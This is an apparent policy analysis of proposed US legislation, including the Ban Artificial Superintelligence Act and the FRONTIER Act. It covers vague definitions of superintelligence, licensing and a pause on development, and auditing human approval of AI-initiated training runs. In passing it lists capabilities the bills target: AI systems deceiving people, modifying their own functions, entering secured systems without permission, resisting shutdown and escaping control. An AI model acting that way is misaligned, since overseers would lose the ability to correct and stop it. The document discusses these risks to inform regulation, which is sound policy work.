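The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, applied the term to a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their 23 September release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies it to a system that exceeds human performance across most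 domains. Both versions also include systems able to disempower humanity.

The change matters because a model that merely equals people at translation, programming and exam questions might have met the earlier definition. But even the later one doesn't specify which people or domains count. Suppose an agency lists 100 domains, and a model beats the average adult in 60 of them but the best expert in only 10. The model would be superintelligent if the agency compared it with the average adult, but far from it if the agency used the best experts. Nobody could test directly whether a model could disempower humanity, so prosecutors would have to rely on experts who disagree. US courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids, and under this one people could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could be forced to dissolve.

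Accounts of the bill also differ on its more specific criteria. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons. Crowell & Moring say the definition of superintelligence itself includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running after a shutdown attempt. Laboratories can test for many of these abilities, but current models have already shown some of them. Read broadly, the ban would cover products that millions of people use. A narrow reading would depend on comparing systems with human intelligence, and there is no agreed way to do that.

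Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act uses a similar idea. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Act's testing programme would assess whether systems could match or exceed human cognition in most domains and change themselves to escape control. An imprecise definition does less harm in this bill because a mistake leads to an unnecessary test instead of a prison sentence.

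The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. That amounts to licensing, so it would need a test of control, which nobody has. If the department struggled to find one, the pause would last longer.

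The sponsors' reasoning resembles maximin because it gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome. It is most persuasive if superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable and other countries would also agree to stop. The bill would make such agreements US policy, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill also seeks a ban. But a ban in two countries would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the American bill as unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, but President Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence.

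### AI systems that build AI

The FRONTIER Act revision that Lau and colleagues describe depends on the phrase "little human involvement", which needs a measurable definition. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some leading developers already report that AI writes a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems. A rule based on the share of code written by AI would cover those developers immediately, even if people still made every important decision.

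Requiring human approval isn't enough to keep humans in control. An employee who approves 400 experiments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An auditor could check who proposed each major training run, how long the reviewer spent on it and how often reviewers rejected proposals. A developer could falsify these records, but the auditor could compare them with computer logs and interview staff.

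Other proposals would go further. Crowell & Moring report that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement, and that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place. A ban based on a model's capabilities could cover an ordinary programming assistant, because a system that programs well can help improve AI. Regulators could more easily enforce a ban on a specific practice, such as letting an AI system start a large training run without a person's approval.

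Congress could begin with the disclosures and base a trigger rule on them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants government to be able to make companies close known safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. If the disclosures showed that agents were choosing and starting large training runs themselves, the trigger could require human approval within a day and prohibit further runs until the developer complied. An inspector could enforce that prohibition using the developer's computing records, without deciding whether the system was more intelligent than a person.
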